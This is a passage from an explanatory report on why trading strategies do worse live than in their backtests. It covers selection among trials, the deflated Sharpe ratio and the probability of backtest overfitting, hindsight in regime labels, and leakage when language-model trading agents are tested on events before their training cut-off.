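Liu then compared each strategy with a leave-one-out average, which is the mean daily return of all the other strategies in the same group, such as those that buy whatever has recently risen. Leaving out the strategy itself avoids comparing it partly with itself. Suppose a strategy returns 6% in the year before launch and 1% in the year after, while its peers return 5% and 0.5%. Its return has fallen by five percentage points, but its lead over its peers has fallen by only half a point.

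The average fall over twelve months was 1.3 points when measured against peers, instead of 3.1. Measuring against peers also reduced the slope linking backtest to live performance from 0.137 to 0.034, and a separate benchmark built from market indices reduced it to 0.025. Liu concludes that marketed backtests mostly reflect conditions that similar strategies shared before launch and contain very little information about a particular strategy's skill.

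The direction of that result is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The slope of 0.137 is for returns rescaled to 10% volatility. Liu's formula for the peer comparison uses returns without that rescaling, so the returns of a strategy with 5% volatility are half as large as their rescaled values. This difference alone could shrink the slope. The original regression also compared strategies of the same type and launch year, which should already have removed much of what they shared. When Liu kept the rescaled returns and added the market index as a control, the six-month slope rose only from 0.210 to 0.214.

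### Launches after good and bad years

A bank may be more likely to launch a strategy when strategies of that kind have just done well. To see whether this matters, Liu took the return of each strategy's peer group in the year before launch and subtracted the group's long-run average. Liu then sorted the strategies into fifths by this difference, from "cold" launches (low) to "hot" ones (high).

Returns rose by about 0.8 points after the coldest launches and fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two hottest fifths, a gap of more than four points. The uncertainty around each fifth is wide. In the regression that compares strategies of the same type and launch year, hot conditions were not significantly linked to the fall in returns. In another regression, which used the fall relative to peers, hotter conditions went with a smaller fall, although Liu reads the coefficient the other way. Only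 the simple comparison of fifths therefore supports the effect.

The sorting involves look-ahead, because the long-run average covers the whole record, including years after the launch that an investor could not have seen at the time. Any rule for deciding which periods count as hot raises further problems.

Liu nevertheless turns the finding into a formula for discounting backtests:

expected live return = 0.137 × backtest return − 5 × heat,

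where heat is the number of standard deviations by which the group's recent return exceeds its long-run average. For a strategy with a 12% backtest return, launched when heat was 1.5, the formula gives 1.6 − 7.5 = −5.9% a year.

The figure of five points per standard deviation looks far too large. If heat is roughly normally distributed, the averages of the hottest and coldest fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. A gap of 4.3 to 5.3 points between them then implies less than two points per standard deviation, which would make the forecast for the same strategy about −1%.

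Liu also ran an out-of-time test, in which a model was trained on strategies launched before the median launch year to predict which would do badly, then scored on later launches. For strategies meant to earn returns, the model had an AUC of 0.81 at predicting which would be among the 25% with the largest declines from backtest to live results. It had an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance, at predicting which would lose money in their first year. Both results would make sense if the model had mainly learned that strategies with high backtests have further to fall. That helps a buyer decide how much of a backtest to ignore, but not which strategy to buy.

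Liu works for Resonanz Capital, an asset manager that supplied the data. Liu says the firm has no financial interest in the strategies and took no part in the analysis, but outsiders can't obtain the data to check the analysis. The returns leave out trading costs, so clients did worse than the live figures show.

The data also exclude strategies that the institutions designed but never launched. Liu argues that the fall from backtest to live results would be larger across all candidates, but it could just as well be smaller. If banks launch the candidates with the best backtests, the rejected ones had weaker backtests, so their results had less room to fall.

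### Four causes of decline

A strategy can do worse after launch for at least four reasons, and each has a different implication for the next test.

A trading strategy can do worse live than in its backtest for four reasons. The first is selection among trials, where the designer tried many rules and kept the one with the best record, which was partly lucky. The second is regression to the mean, which can occur without any search, as a single, untuned rule will usually do worse after an exceptional year. The third is crowding, where the profit was real but shrank as other traders pursued it. The fourth is real change, meaning concept shift unrelated to who trades on the strategy. Crowding is also concept shift, but the strategy's own success causes it.

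| Cause | When the decline should begin | Which strategies should lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among trials | When the data used for choosing end | Those with the most variants tried |
| Regression to the mean | After any extreme run | Those with the most extreme recent results |
| Crowding | When other traders learn of the strategy | Those that are cheap to copy on a large scale |
| Real change | On a date unrelated to launch | All those that rely on the same relationship, old or new |

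The evidence for selection is the most consistent. Among the Quantopian algorithms, the gap between backtest and later performance was larger when the author had run more backtests. Among the banks' strategies, the most complex lost 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest, according to MathInvestor. Complex rules give a designer more settings to tune. Falck and colleagues found the same pattern in academic research. Anomalies that took more than two operations to calculate kept about 43% of their Sharpe ratio after publication, while simpler ones kept about 92%. Anomalies also faded more if their original record depended heavily on a few observations.

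To test for regression to the mean, Liu checked whether banks launched each strategy at the peak of a lucky run. Liu compared each strategy's six-month return at launch with its returns at 999 random draws from the previous three years. Returns at launch were slightly below average, and only 5.3% of strategies stood out at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. Returns were high for years before launch and dropped at about the launch date, as they would if the rule itself had been selected for its past returns, so the end of a brief lucky run does not fully explain the fall.

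The evidence that crowding contributed is weaker. Falck and colleagues measured how easily large investors could trade each anomaly, for example by the size of the companies involved. These measures explained 11% of the variation in how much of the Sharpe ratio remained. Publication year and the measures of overfitting together explained 45%, and adding the measures of how easily investors could trade raised that only to 47%. Average profits also began to flatten about a year and a half before formal publication. Early drafts may have been circulating by then, but they think the decline was possibly too fast for an inflow of money to explain.

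Liu counted how many strategies of the same kind launched in the same year and found no link between that number and the average fall in performance. The count is a rough measure because one popular strategy can attract more money than twenty unpopular ones, and Liu had no data on the sums invested.

Comparisons between countries also leave open whether crowding or selection explains the decline. Jacobs and Müller examined more than two million monthly observations of anomalies across countries and found that returns declined reliably after publication only in the United States, according to Quantpedia's *In-Sample vs. Out-Of-Sample Analysis of Trading Strategies*. Crowding could explain this if traders moved first into the market where trading is cheapest. Selection could also explain it, because researchers who searched mainly US data would have inflated mainly the US results.

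Real change in the markets is the hardest cause to isolate. It can't easily explain why returns fell around launch dates spread over 17 years, unless banks chose those dates because of market conditions. But about a third of Liu's strategies launched between 2019 and 2021, so the unusual markets that followed strongly affect the average.

Year of publication was the best single predictor in Falck and colleagues' study, explaining 30% of the variation. Each later year was associated with an additional loss of five percentage points of the original Sharpe ratio. There are several possible explanations. Researchers may have searched harder as the obvious anomalies ran out, and hedge funds may have copied new ones faster. The data also end in 2014, so the post-publication record of an anomaly published in 2008 covers only the financial crisis and its aftermath. A change in the market during those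 years would look like an effect of publication date.

### What selection does to a record

Selection is the one cause whose effect a developer can calculate in advance. Suppose a designer tries 100 independent strategies on five years of data, and none has any skill. Each true Sharpe ratio is zero, but each measured ratio has a standard error of about 1/√5 = 0.45. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The best strategy will therefore show an annual Sharpe ratio of about

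2.51 / √5 = 1.12.

If the designer had tried only that strategy, a Sharpe ratio of 1.12 would look convincing, because a strategy without skill has only a 0.6% chance of scoring so high over five years. With 100 such strategies, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 45%. The strategy's expected Sharpe ratio after launch is zero, even though nothing in the market has changed.

Harvey (2015) showed 200 series of random returns in a presentation, all with a true average of zero. By chance, one had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91, which most researchers would call significant.

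A longer backtest makes a worthless strategy less likely to look good by chance. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) includes an approximate formula for the minimum length in years, 2 ln N / E², where N is the number of independent trials and E is the expected Sharpe ratio of the best strategy when all of them are worthless. To keep E to 1 with 100 trials, the formula gives 9.2 years. The exact calculation gives 6.3 years, which is the square of 2.51, the expected maximum of 100 independent standard normal draws.

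The same arithmetic applies to an out-of-time window. Suppose the designer picks the strategy that did best on the five years of data and tests it once on the next two. Its expected Sharpe ratio on those two years is zero, and the chance of exceeding 1 is about 8%, so it will probably fail the test. But suppose the designer then tests other candidates on the same two years, until ten independent ones have been tried. The best of the ten will have a ratio of 1.09 on average, and the chance that at least one exceeds 1 is 56%. If the designer tests all 100, the best will average 1.77. This is higher than on the original five years because Sharpe ratios vary more by chance over a shorter window.

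Designers can also use what they know about a later period without running anything on it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that experienced researchers know how markets behaved in recent years and may build that knowledge into a strategy, perhaps unconsciously. Someone who designs a strategy in 2026 and holds out 2020 already knows that share prices crashed that March and then recovered, so the test isn't blind even if the strategy was fitted only to earlier data.

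They also object that the later window is often too short to support a conclusion, and they cite advice against holding out data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of weekly trading. Their main complaint is that the method doesn't account for how many strategies the designer tried. That complaint applies when people have reused the window. When a single candidate is tested on a fresh window, the number of earlier trials doesn't bias its score.

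### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless, independent trials would reach on average, for which Lopez de Prado (2015) gives the approximation

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

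V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a value of the standard normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With N = 100, the part in square brackets is 2.53, close to the exact value of 2.51.

The next step measures how far the chosen strategy's ratio, SR, exceeds SR₀:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + ((kurtosis − 1) / 4) × SR²)].

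T is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period, not per year. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common. A DSR of 0.95 means a strategy with a true ratio of SR₀ would score below the observed ratio 95% of the time.

Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months, which is 1.5 / √12 = 0.433 per month. If the strategies' Sharpe ratios differ only by chance, √V is about 1/√59 = 0.130, and SR₀ is 0.130 × 2.53 = 0.329. With normal returns, DSR is 0.78, well below the usual threshold of 0.95. If the designer had tried only this strategy, the benchmark would be zero instead of SR₀, and DSR would be 0.999. If the returns have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, as with a strategy that has occasional large losses, DSR falls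 to 0.73. With normal returns, the best of 100 strategies would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.94 to reach a DSR of 0.95.

The correction is only as accurate as the count of trials, and designers have little reason to report failures. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system that logs every distinct evaluation automatically, so the count doesn't depend on the designer's memory. Counting every trial can make the threshold, SR₀, very high. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), the log held 545 trials and the test lasted 139 days. SR₀ for one strategy was 0.26 a day, equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.1, and none of the strategies came close to their thresholds. A test that short could hardly have confirmed any realistic strategy after so many trials.

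Counting every trial separately can also set too strict a threshold, because variants of one strategy tend to win and lose together. A hundred near-copies are much less likely to include a lucky winner than a hundred unrelated strategies. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* therefore uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials. Correlation also affects *VST* (2026), which selected 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. All 20 had Sharpe ratios between 1.50 and 1.98 on the development data. These ratios exceeded the threshold for 852 independent trials, as did those of only 47 candidates in total. Because the candidates were correlated, the true threshold was probably lower.

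*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, even if it passes every correction for multiple trials.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues instead test the process of choosing a strategy. They define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the probability that the strategy with the best in-sample record ranks below the median of all candidates on other data.

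To estimate it, the designer needs the returns of every strategy tried, not just the winner's. The designer cuts the whole period into an even number of equal blocks, commonly 16, and takes every possible way of putting half of them into one set and half into the other. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways. For each, the designer finds the best strategy on one set and its rank on the other, counting up from the worst. The relative rank is

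ω = rank / (N + 1),

and its log-odds are λ = ln[ω / (1 − ω)], which is negative when the strategy ranks below the median. PBO is the share of splits in which λ is negative.

For example, if the winner among 99 strategies ranks 30th from the bottom on the other set, ω is 0.30 and λ is −0.85, so that split counts towards PBO. If none of the strategies has skill, the in-sample winner is equally likely to have any rank on the other set, and PBO should average about 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if PBO is above 5%. In one of their examples, PBO was 74%, and the chosen strategy lost money on the other set in about 78% of splits. For a real investment strategy, the figures were about 4% and 3%.

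A strategy chosen with a low PBO can still lose money. For example, PBO is zero if every candidate loses money but the chosen one reliably loses the least. Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the probability of a loss. PBO can also be misleading if the designer leaves out failed trials, or if there are too few candidates for the ranks to be informative.

### Why the corrections miss a changed world

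Both methods account for luck in a past record, but not for the order of the returns. Suppose one strategy earned 2% a month on average for 30 months and then nothing for the next 30, and another had the same returns with the two halves swapped. Their average, volatility, skewness and kurtosis are identical, so with the same number of trials they have the same deflated Sharpe ratio, even though most investors would rather own the second.

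The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) also ignores the order of the blocks when the measure is the Sharpe ratio, because it uses every combination of them. In many of the splits, the designer chooses a strategy on later data and tests it on earlier data. Like other forms of cross-validation, this suits stable conditions better than changing ones.

Even a correction that used the order of returns would have only past returns to use. A high deflated ratio supports the claim that a strategy had a real advantage during the backtest, but it doesn't show whether the advantage will last. The two-futures argument implies the same limit for any historical record. In the 1990s, Lee's link between the value and size factors would easily have survived a correction for all 30 pairs in that study, but it still vanished.

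## How periods are labelled as regimes, and why the labels mislead

A strategy can pass every correction for luck and still have been tested in only one kind of market. The usual fix is to test a system in several regimes and report a score for each. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of trading systems built from language models, proposes this as a minimum standard because most evaluations last six to twelve months and stay within one regime. The Sharpe ratios reported for TradingAgents, one of the systems surveyed, were 5.60 to 8.21, but they came from three months in early 2024, when the shares it traded were rallying and a simple trend-following rule could also have done well.

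To report results by regime, researchers must first decide which dates belong to which regime. They use several kinds of rule for this, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

### How the rules work

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. Many researchers use the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility over the next month, calculated from option prices. *FinRegimeBench* (Han and Qu, 2026) groups days by whether the VIX is below 15, from 15 to 25, or 25 and above. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) counts a month as stressed if the VIX is above 29.1, the 90th percentile of its own sample. A VIX of 27 therefore falls in the top band under the first rule but does not count as stressed under the second.

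Researchers often use official dates to label recessions. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, picks the months when US economic activity peaked and bottomed out. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee looks at employment, income, spending, sales and industrial production, but has no fixed rule for weighing them. The more mechanical Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year.

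A hidden Markov model estimates regimes from the data. As *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) explains, the model assumes that a series switches between a few unobserved states, each with its own volatility, and that the probabilities of moving from one state to another are fixed. The fitted model gives each date a probability of belonging to each state. The analyst then has to name the states, for example by calling the most volatile one "crisis".

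Change-point methods search for dates at which the average or volatility of a series shifts, and split the series there. The segments have no labels, so two crises ten years apart are treated as unrelated until the analyst adds a rule for grouping similar segments. Clustering groups days with similar features, whatever their dates, but the analyst has to choose the features and usually the number of groups.

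### Labels known only in hindsight

The NBER's committee waits until it has no doubt about a turning point, and until statisticians have made their usual revisions to the data.

| Peak | Peak announced | Trough | Trough announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | July 1980 | July 1981 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | November 1982 | July 1983 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | March 1991 | December 1992 |
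| March 2001 | November 2001 | November 2001 | July 2003 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | June 2009 | September 2010 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | April 2020 | July 2021 |

The US recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were over before the NBER committee that dates recessions announced that they had begun. A lender could use the official dates to describe how its model did in past recessions. But if a test lets the model switch to stricter settings on the official start date, the test has look-ahead, because that date wasn't known at the time.

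Hidden Markov models can have the same fault on a scale of days. Suppose a model has two states, calm and crisis, and gives a 0.10 probability of crisis before day one. The return on day one is three times likelier in a crisis than in calm. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a crisis by three:

(0.10 / 0.90) × 3 = 1/3, which is a probability of 0.25.

On day two, the return is eight times likelier in a crisis. The model also has a 0.95 probability that a crisis continues to the next day, and a 0.02 probability that a calm day leads to a crisis. Relative to its likelihood in calm, the likelihood of day two's return is

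- 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 1 = 7.65 if day one was a crisis, and
- 0.02 × 8 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.14 if day one was calm.

The revised probability that day one was a crisis is therefore

(0.25 × 7.65) / (0.25 × 7.65 + 0.75 × 1.14) = 0.69.

At the time, the model estimates a 0.25 probability of crisis on day one, so with a threshold of 0.5 it labels the day calm. With later data, it revises the probability to 0.69 and changes the label to crisis. Statisticians call the first estimate a filtered probability and the revised one a smoothed probability.

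Suppose a strategy sells its shares whenever the label is "crisis", and the market falls 3% on day one and 5% on day two. A backtest with smoothed labels avoids both losses. A trader with live labels learns of the crisis only at the end of day two, when the crisis probability for that day reaches 0.73, and has already lost about 8%.

Smoothed labels are more accurate as history because they use more evidence. *ASRI* (2026), which describes an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, uses them for past regimes but recommends filtered labels for live use. However, *Frequency Structure of AMM Liquidity Pools* (2026) points out that filtered labels are still retrospective if the analyst fitted the model once to the complete record. In the example, if an analyst estimates the 0.95 and the 0.02 from data up to 2026 and then labels the summer of 2007, the estimates already include the crash of 2008.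 Liu's measure of hot launches has a similar flaw.

The remedy is to refit the model as the test moves forward. *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation* (2026) does this for 436 months, from January 1990 to April 2026, fitting each model only to earlier months. *Explainable Regime Aware Investing* (2026) warns that refitting can cause label switching, in which the states swap numbers between fits, so that state 2 means crisis in one month and calm in the next. Labels assigned in real time can also switch back and forth too often. To prevent this, *Anchored Identification* allows its trading signal to change only after four full months in the current regime, which is twice as long as the entire 2020 recession.

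Forecasts that depend on regimes can look much weaker when the regimes are estimated only from past data. Lee (2026), in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*, rechecked a reported link from the value factor to the size factor. Adding the value factor's history made forecasts worse from 2010 to 2024 when regimes were estimated using only data available at the time. It also worsened forecasts that ignored regimes, so hindsight in the labels may not explain the earlier result.

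### Labels built from the outcome

Some labels are available in time but use some of the same data as the result they are supposed to explain. Suppose daily returns are pure noise, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. If an analyst labels every day with a gain "bull" and every other day "bear", a fund that always holds the market will earn about 0.8% on the average bull day and lose about 0.8% on the average bear day. The fund's returns appear to depend heavily on the regime, although the data contain no regimes.

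*Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), a study of a gold-trading strategy, labels days as bull or bear using the strategy's own signal. The Sharpe ratio was 3.82 on the 1,628 bull days and −0.02 on the 1,116 bear days, which the paper presents as confirmation that the strategy works as intended. But the strategy holds gold only when the signal is favourable, so the near-zero result on bear days mostly reflects that it was holding little or nothing. Testing how it handles a falling gold price would require labelling days by something other than the signal.

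Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of this problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. They trained a neural network to forecast share returns and tested whether it internally represented bull, bear and sideways markets, which they labelled using a hidden Markov model. In an earlier version of the study, a classifier recovered the labels perfectly from the network's internal features, with an F1 score of 1.00. F1 combines precision and recall, and chance is about 0.33 with three classes.

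The network had two unfair advantages. Three of its inputs, including the VIX and the market's return, overlapped with the data used to make the labels. Roy and colleagues had also trained it to predict the labels as a side task. When they removed both advantages and tightened other parts of the test, F1 fell to 0.398. A simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from an untrained network scored 0.364. With either advantage alone, the network scored no more than about 0.40, so checking for one at a time would have missed the problem. Roy and colleagues withdrew all five findings of the earlier version, each of which had passed conventional checks.

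### Rules that disagree

Even careful rules can put the same date in different regimes. The model in *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (2026) detects all six US recessions between 1972 and 2019, and in five of them its probability of recession drops to nearly zero exactly when the NBER's expansion begins. It matches the NBER's starting dates less well, dating the 2001 recession to the same quarter, three others a quarter late, and the remaining two with a larger difference. Those early months matter most to a lender that wants to know how its own model performs when conditions change.

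In FinRegimeBench, Han and Qu test how much such choices affect research conclusions. They collected prices for 20 cryptocurrency pairs, 50 US shares and 30 exchange rates, and summarized each 30-day stretch in each market with 30 numbers that describe volatility and correlations. They then trained seven kinds of neural network on one market, without regime labels, to produce compact descriptions of these stretches. They applied each network unchanged to another market, sorted its descriptions into three clusters, and checked whether the clusters matched the regime labels there. As a baseline, they clustered the 30 numbers directly. The main test covered 2023 and 2024, which came after all the training data.

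They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It takes every pair of stretches and counts how often the clusters and the labels agree that the two belong together, then corrects for chance:

ARI = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement).

An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 means two sets of labels match perfectly, and random labels score 0 on average. If two rules each label 50 of 100 days as crisis, their ARI is 0.64 when they agree on 90 of the days and 0.09 when they agree on 66.

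Han and Qu used several families of labels. To see what each family rewards, they measured how well it matches clusters based on volatility alone.

| Market | Rule for the labels | Match with volatility clusters (ARI) |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies | Market phases dated by hand | −0.02 |
| US shares | VIX below 15, 15 to 25, 25 or more | 0.10 |
| US shares | Sahm indicator below 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1 or more | −0.02 |
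| US shares | NBER recession dates | No result |
| Exchange rates | Quartiles of volatility in the training years | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Commodities | Quartiles of volatility in the training years | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Property funds | Quartiles of volatility in the training years | 0.28 |
| Bonds | Quartiles of volatility in the training years | 0.37 |

The recession label has no result because the test years contained no recession. Every period had the same label, so the label could not distinguish good methods from bad ones.

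The main comparison used the hand-dated phases, the VIX bands and the exchange-rate quartiles. The baseline averaged an ARI of 0.070. Two of the seven networks scored higher, at 0.092 and 0.088, and the other five scored lower. In the 100-day example, the best network's lead is equivalent to agreeing on 66 days instead of 64.

Even this small lead didn't hold when Han and Qu repeated the test on earlier years for shares and exchange rates. The table gives the average lead over the baseline for each of the two best networks in the main test and for one other.

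| Network | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg-TN | −0.132 | +0.011 | −0.101 | +0.009 |
| SimCLR+VC | −0.188 | +0.020 | −0.105 | +0.024 |
| Barlow Twins | −0.168 | +0.154 | +0.005 | +0.012 |

All three networks did much worse than the baseline in 2017–18, but a researcher who had tested them only on 2019–20 or 2023–24 would have concluded that all three helped.

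Han and Qu trained each network 20 times, and the differences between networks and baseline were so consistent that some p-values in the main test were below 0.001. When they instead resampled blocks of dates within 2023–24, the interval for every gain that had looked significant included zero. As in the German mine, repeating the training measured how much the results varied between training runs, but not how much they depended on the dates tested.

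The results also depended on the number of clusters. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the p-value for VICReg-TN's advantage was below 10⁻¹⁵ with two clusters, 0.27 with three, 0.0002 with four and 0.25 with six. Scores for change-point methods depended on how the researchers labelled the segments. PELT, one such method, had an average ARI of 0.049 when they numbered segments in rotation and 0.140 when they gave similar segments the same label.

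In commodities, the same kind of label led to opposite conclusions in different years. With volatility quartiles as labels, all 11 learned methods in a wider comparison beat the baseline in 2021–22, and none did in 2023–24. Most of the reversal came from the baseline, whose score rose from −0.007 to 0.197. With the Sahm labels, which don't depend on market prices, every method scored close to zero.

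That last result could mean that price data reveal little about recessions, or that clustering is a poor way to find regimes even when they exist. To investigate, Han and Qu simulated markets with known regimes. In one, daily volatility was 0.8% in calm periods, 1.2% in recoveries and 2.0% under stress, and correlations also differed. The baseline still scored only 0.28. In another, the regimes differed only in whether a market move tended to continue or reverse the next day, and the baseline scored 0.001. They simulated only one series for each case, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a method based on volatility can clearly miss a regime that matters to a trading model.

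### Few episodes behind many days

Labelling by the day makes the evidence look far larger than it is. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) uses 21 million daily observations of US shares from 2016 to 2025. It labels 250,036 of them "contraction" and 219,743 "crisis". All of these come from February to April 2020, so they provide detailed evidence about only one crash.

A standard formula gives the effective sample size when observations come in groups. Suppose a record has N crisis days in episodes of m days each, and ρ is the correlation between a system's results on two days of the same episode. Then

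effective number of days = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With three crises of 60 days and a correlation of 0.3 between days in the same crisis, the 180 crisis days count as 180 / 18.7 = 9.6 independent days. Even if each crisis had lasted for years, the total could not exceed 3 / 0.3 = 10. If a system performs about the same throughout each crisis, the correlation is close to 1 and the effective number of independent days is close to three, the number of crises.

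If a crisis continues each day with probability p, it lasts 1 / (1 − p) days on average. In the simulated market of *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), p is 0.978, so the average crisis lasts about 45 trading days. Crises take up 4.8% of the time, so 1,500 trading days, or about six years, contain an average of 72 crisis days, which amounts to between one and two crises.

In the earlier version of FinRegimeBench, the cryptocurrency test had 730 stretches but only two episodes, one of stress and one of recovery, so any difference between them could come from the regime or from anything else that changed between those dates. The VIX labels had 92 episodes in about four years, but that count is inflated because each crossing of a threshold starts a new episode. If the VIX goes from 14.9 to 15.1 and back, that makes three episodes, even though market conditions have barely changed.

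With so few real episodes, small decisions can largely determine the results. Han and Qu later removed the first 29 cryptocurrency stretches because they shared some returns with the training period. This lowered one change-point method's adjusted Rand index (ARI) from 0.433 to 0.055 and raised PELT's from −0.022 to 0.206.

Some researchers count each episode as one observation. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) tests a safety gate that decides when a stock-ranking model should stop trading. It uses five stress periods and three calm ones between 2018 and 2024, without adjusting the gate for any of them. The gate was right in seven of the eight periods, compared with five for a rule based on the VIX. Each was right in four of the five stress periods, so the gate's whole advantage comes from two calm periods.

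A single verdict on a whole period can also hide what happened within it. The gate counts as correctly active in 2018, a calm year, although it kept the model out of the market on 61.8% of days. Even a perfect score in five crises would be weak evidence, because it is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the same calculation as for unseen crashes.

### A change in medical coding

Hospitals also have regimes, some with exact start dates. In October 2015, the United States replaced its ICD-9 diagnosis codes with the more detailed ICD-10. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and 99.8% of diagnoses used the new system in the first month. Hospitals knew the date in advance, so labelling the periods before and after it required no hindsight.

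The apparent change still depended on the rules for grouping codes. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, studied insurance claims from more than 18 million people. When the diagnosis codes switched, the recorded rate of heart attacks rose by 131.5% under a grouping system that health insurers use to share costs, but did not change meaningfully under another widely used system. The insurers' system had begun to count a type of heart attack that the other had always included. In both systems, about one category in six rose or fell by at least 20%, but none of the 19 broadest disease groups did.

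Recoding inputs can also worsen a model's performance, as with the tumour-size fields in the US cancer records. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a neural network trained on records up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its AUC declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, looked for the same break without using its date. They grouped the codes into broad categories common to both systems, then clustered the years 2008 to 2019 by how similar a Boston hospital's data were. The years split into an early and a late group close to when the codes changed. Models that predict deaths in hospital generally did better when trained and tested on data from the same side of the split.

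The researchers also tested whether the groups of years with similar data matched the groups with similar model performance, and found p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for most measures. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test treats the 12 years as independent. Any quantity that drifts slowly will split into early and late years. If two such quantities split one year apart, as the data and one measure of performance did, the test gives a p-value of about 0.015, whether or not they are related. The hospital had also blurred its dates to protect patients, so the timing of the break is uncertain by a year or so.

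### What regime-by-regime results can still provide

A table of results by regime is a useful record of the conditions a system has met. For the lender, it could list periods of rising unemployment, high interest rates and payment relief, with the dates and number of episodes for each. Rows with no episodes may matter most, because more data from other conditions can't fill them.

A user who expects more crises can also give the crisis results more weight, on the assumption that the next crisis will resemble the previous ones.

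Analysts can avoid some of the faults by fixing the labels before they see any results. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) explains that an analyst who can define regimes afterwards could, in the extreme case, give every date its own regime. Those labels would fit every past result but could not predict any new ones.

Labels should also use only information that people had at the time, which means allowing for publication delays. Han and Qu, for example, apply each month's Sahm value only from the middle of the following month, once the government has published the unemployment figures.

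Reporting results under several labelling rules shows whether a conclusion depends on any one of them. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* repeats its analysis with VIX thresholds at the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles and finds the same pattern each time. This suggests that the finding does not depend on the exact threshold, but the 35 stress months in the main analysis come from about six well-known episodes, most of which are still labelled as stress when the threshold changes. Defining stress by unemployment or credit losses instead of the VIX would be a harder test. Analysts should report every rule they tried, because choosing the most favourable one is another form of selection among trials.

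*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) follows most of this advice. It labels each day by the direction and volatility of the bitcoin price, and compares volatility only with earlier days. The researchers built the labels without using data on the agents' trades and published the label file. They also matched each trade to the previous day's label, so that no label used a closing price from after the trade began. These precautions make the labels trustworthy, but the study covers only 208 days, and only 13 of them combined rising prices with high volatility.

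## Testing language models on events after their training cut-off

A language model learns from a large share of the public web, including articles about events that researchers later ask it to predict. If a researcher gives a model market data from early 2022 and asks it to trade, its training data may already include reports of how the year ended. Splitting the input data by date doesn't help, because the model can still draw on information stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The relevant date is the training cut-off, the latest date that the training data covers, according to the developer.

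Most research on this problem concerns trading agents, which are language models that read prices and news and place orders. Markets produce dated outcomes every day, and a model that remembered them from its training data would have an obvious advantage.

### How the future gets into a test

Training data can reveal part of the answer to a question without containing the question itself. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of whether a country will enter a recession by late 2023. Training text from 2024 may describe job losses and budget cuts there, which would reveal much of the answer.

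A backtest can also give an agent news too early. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. If a company reports its earnings at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes, these backtests let a strategy read the headline and still trade at the 16:00 price. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade on data from 2026. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next market opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trading on these headlines earned 103.0 basis points per trade under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second.

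Much of that false profit depends on trading at the price from before the news. Wang also let language-model agents see the evening's headlines early but made them trade at the next opening, when prices already reflected the news. Their returns did not measurably improve.

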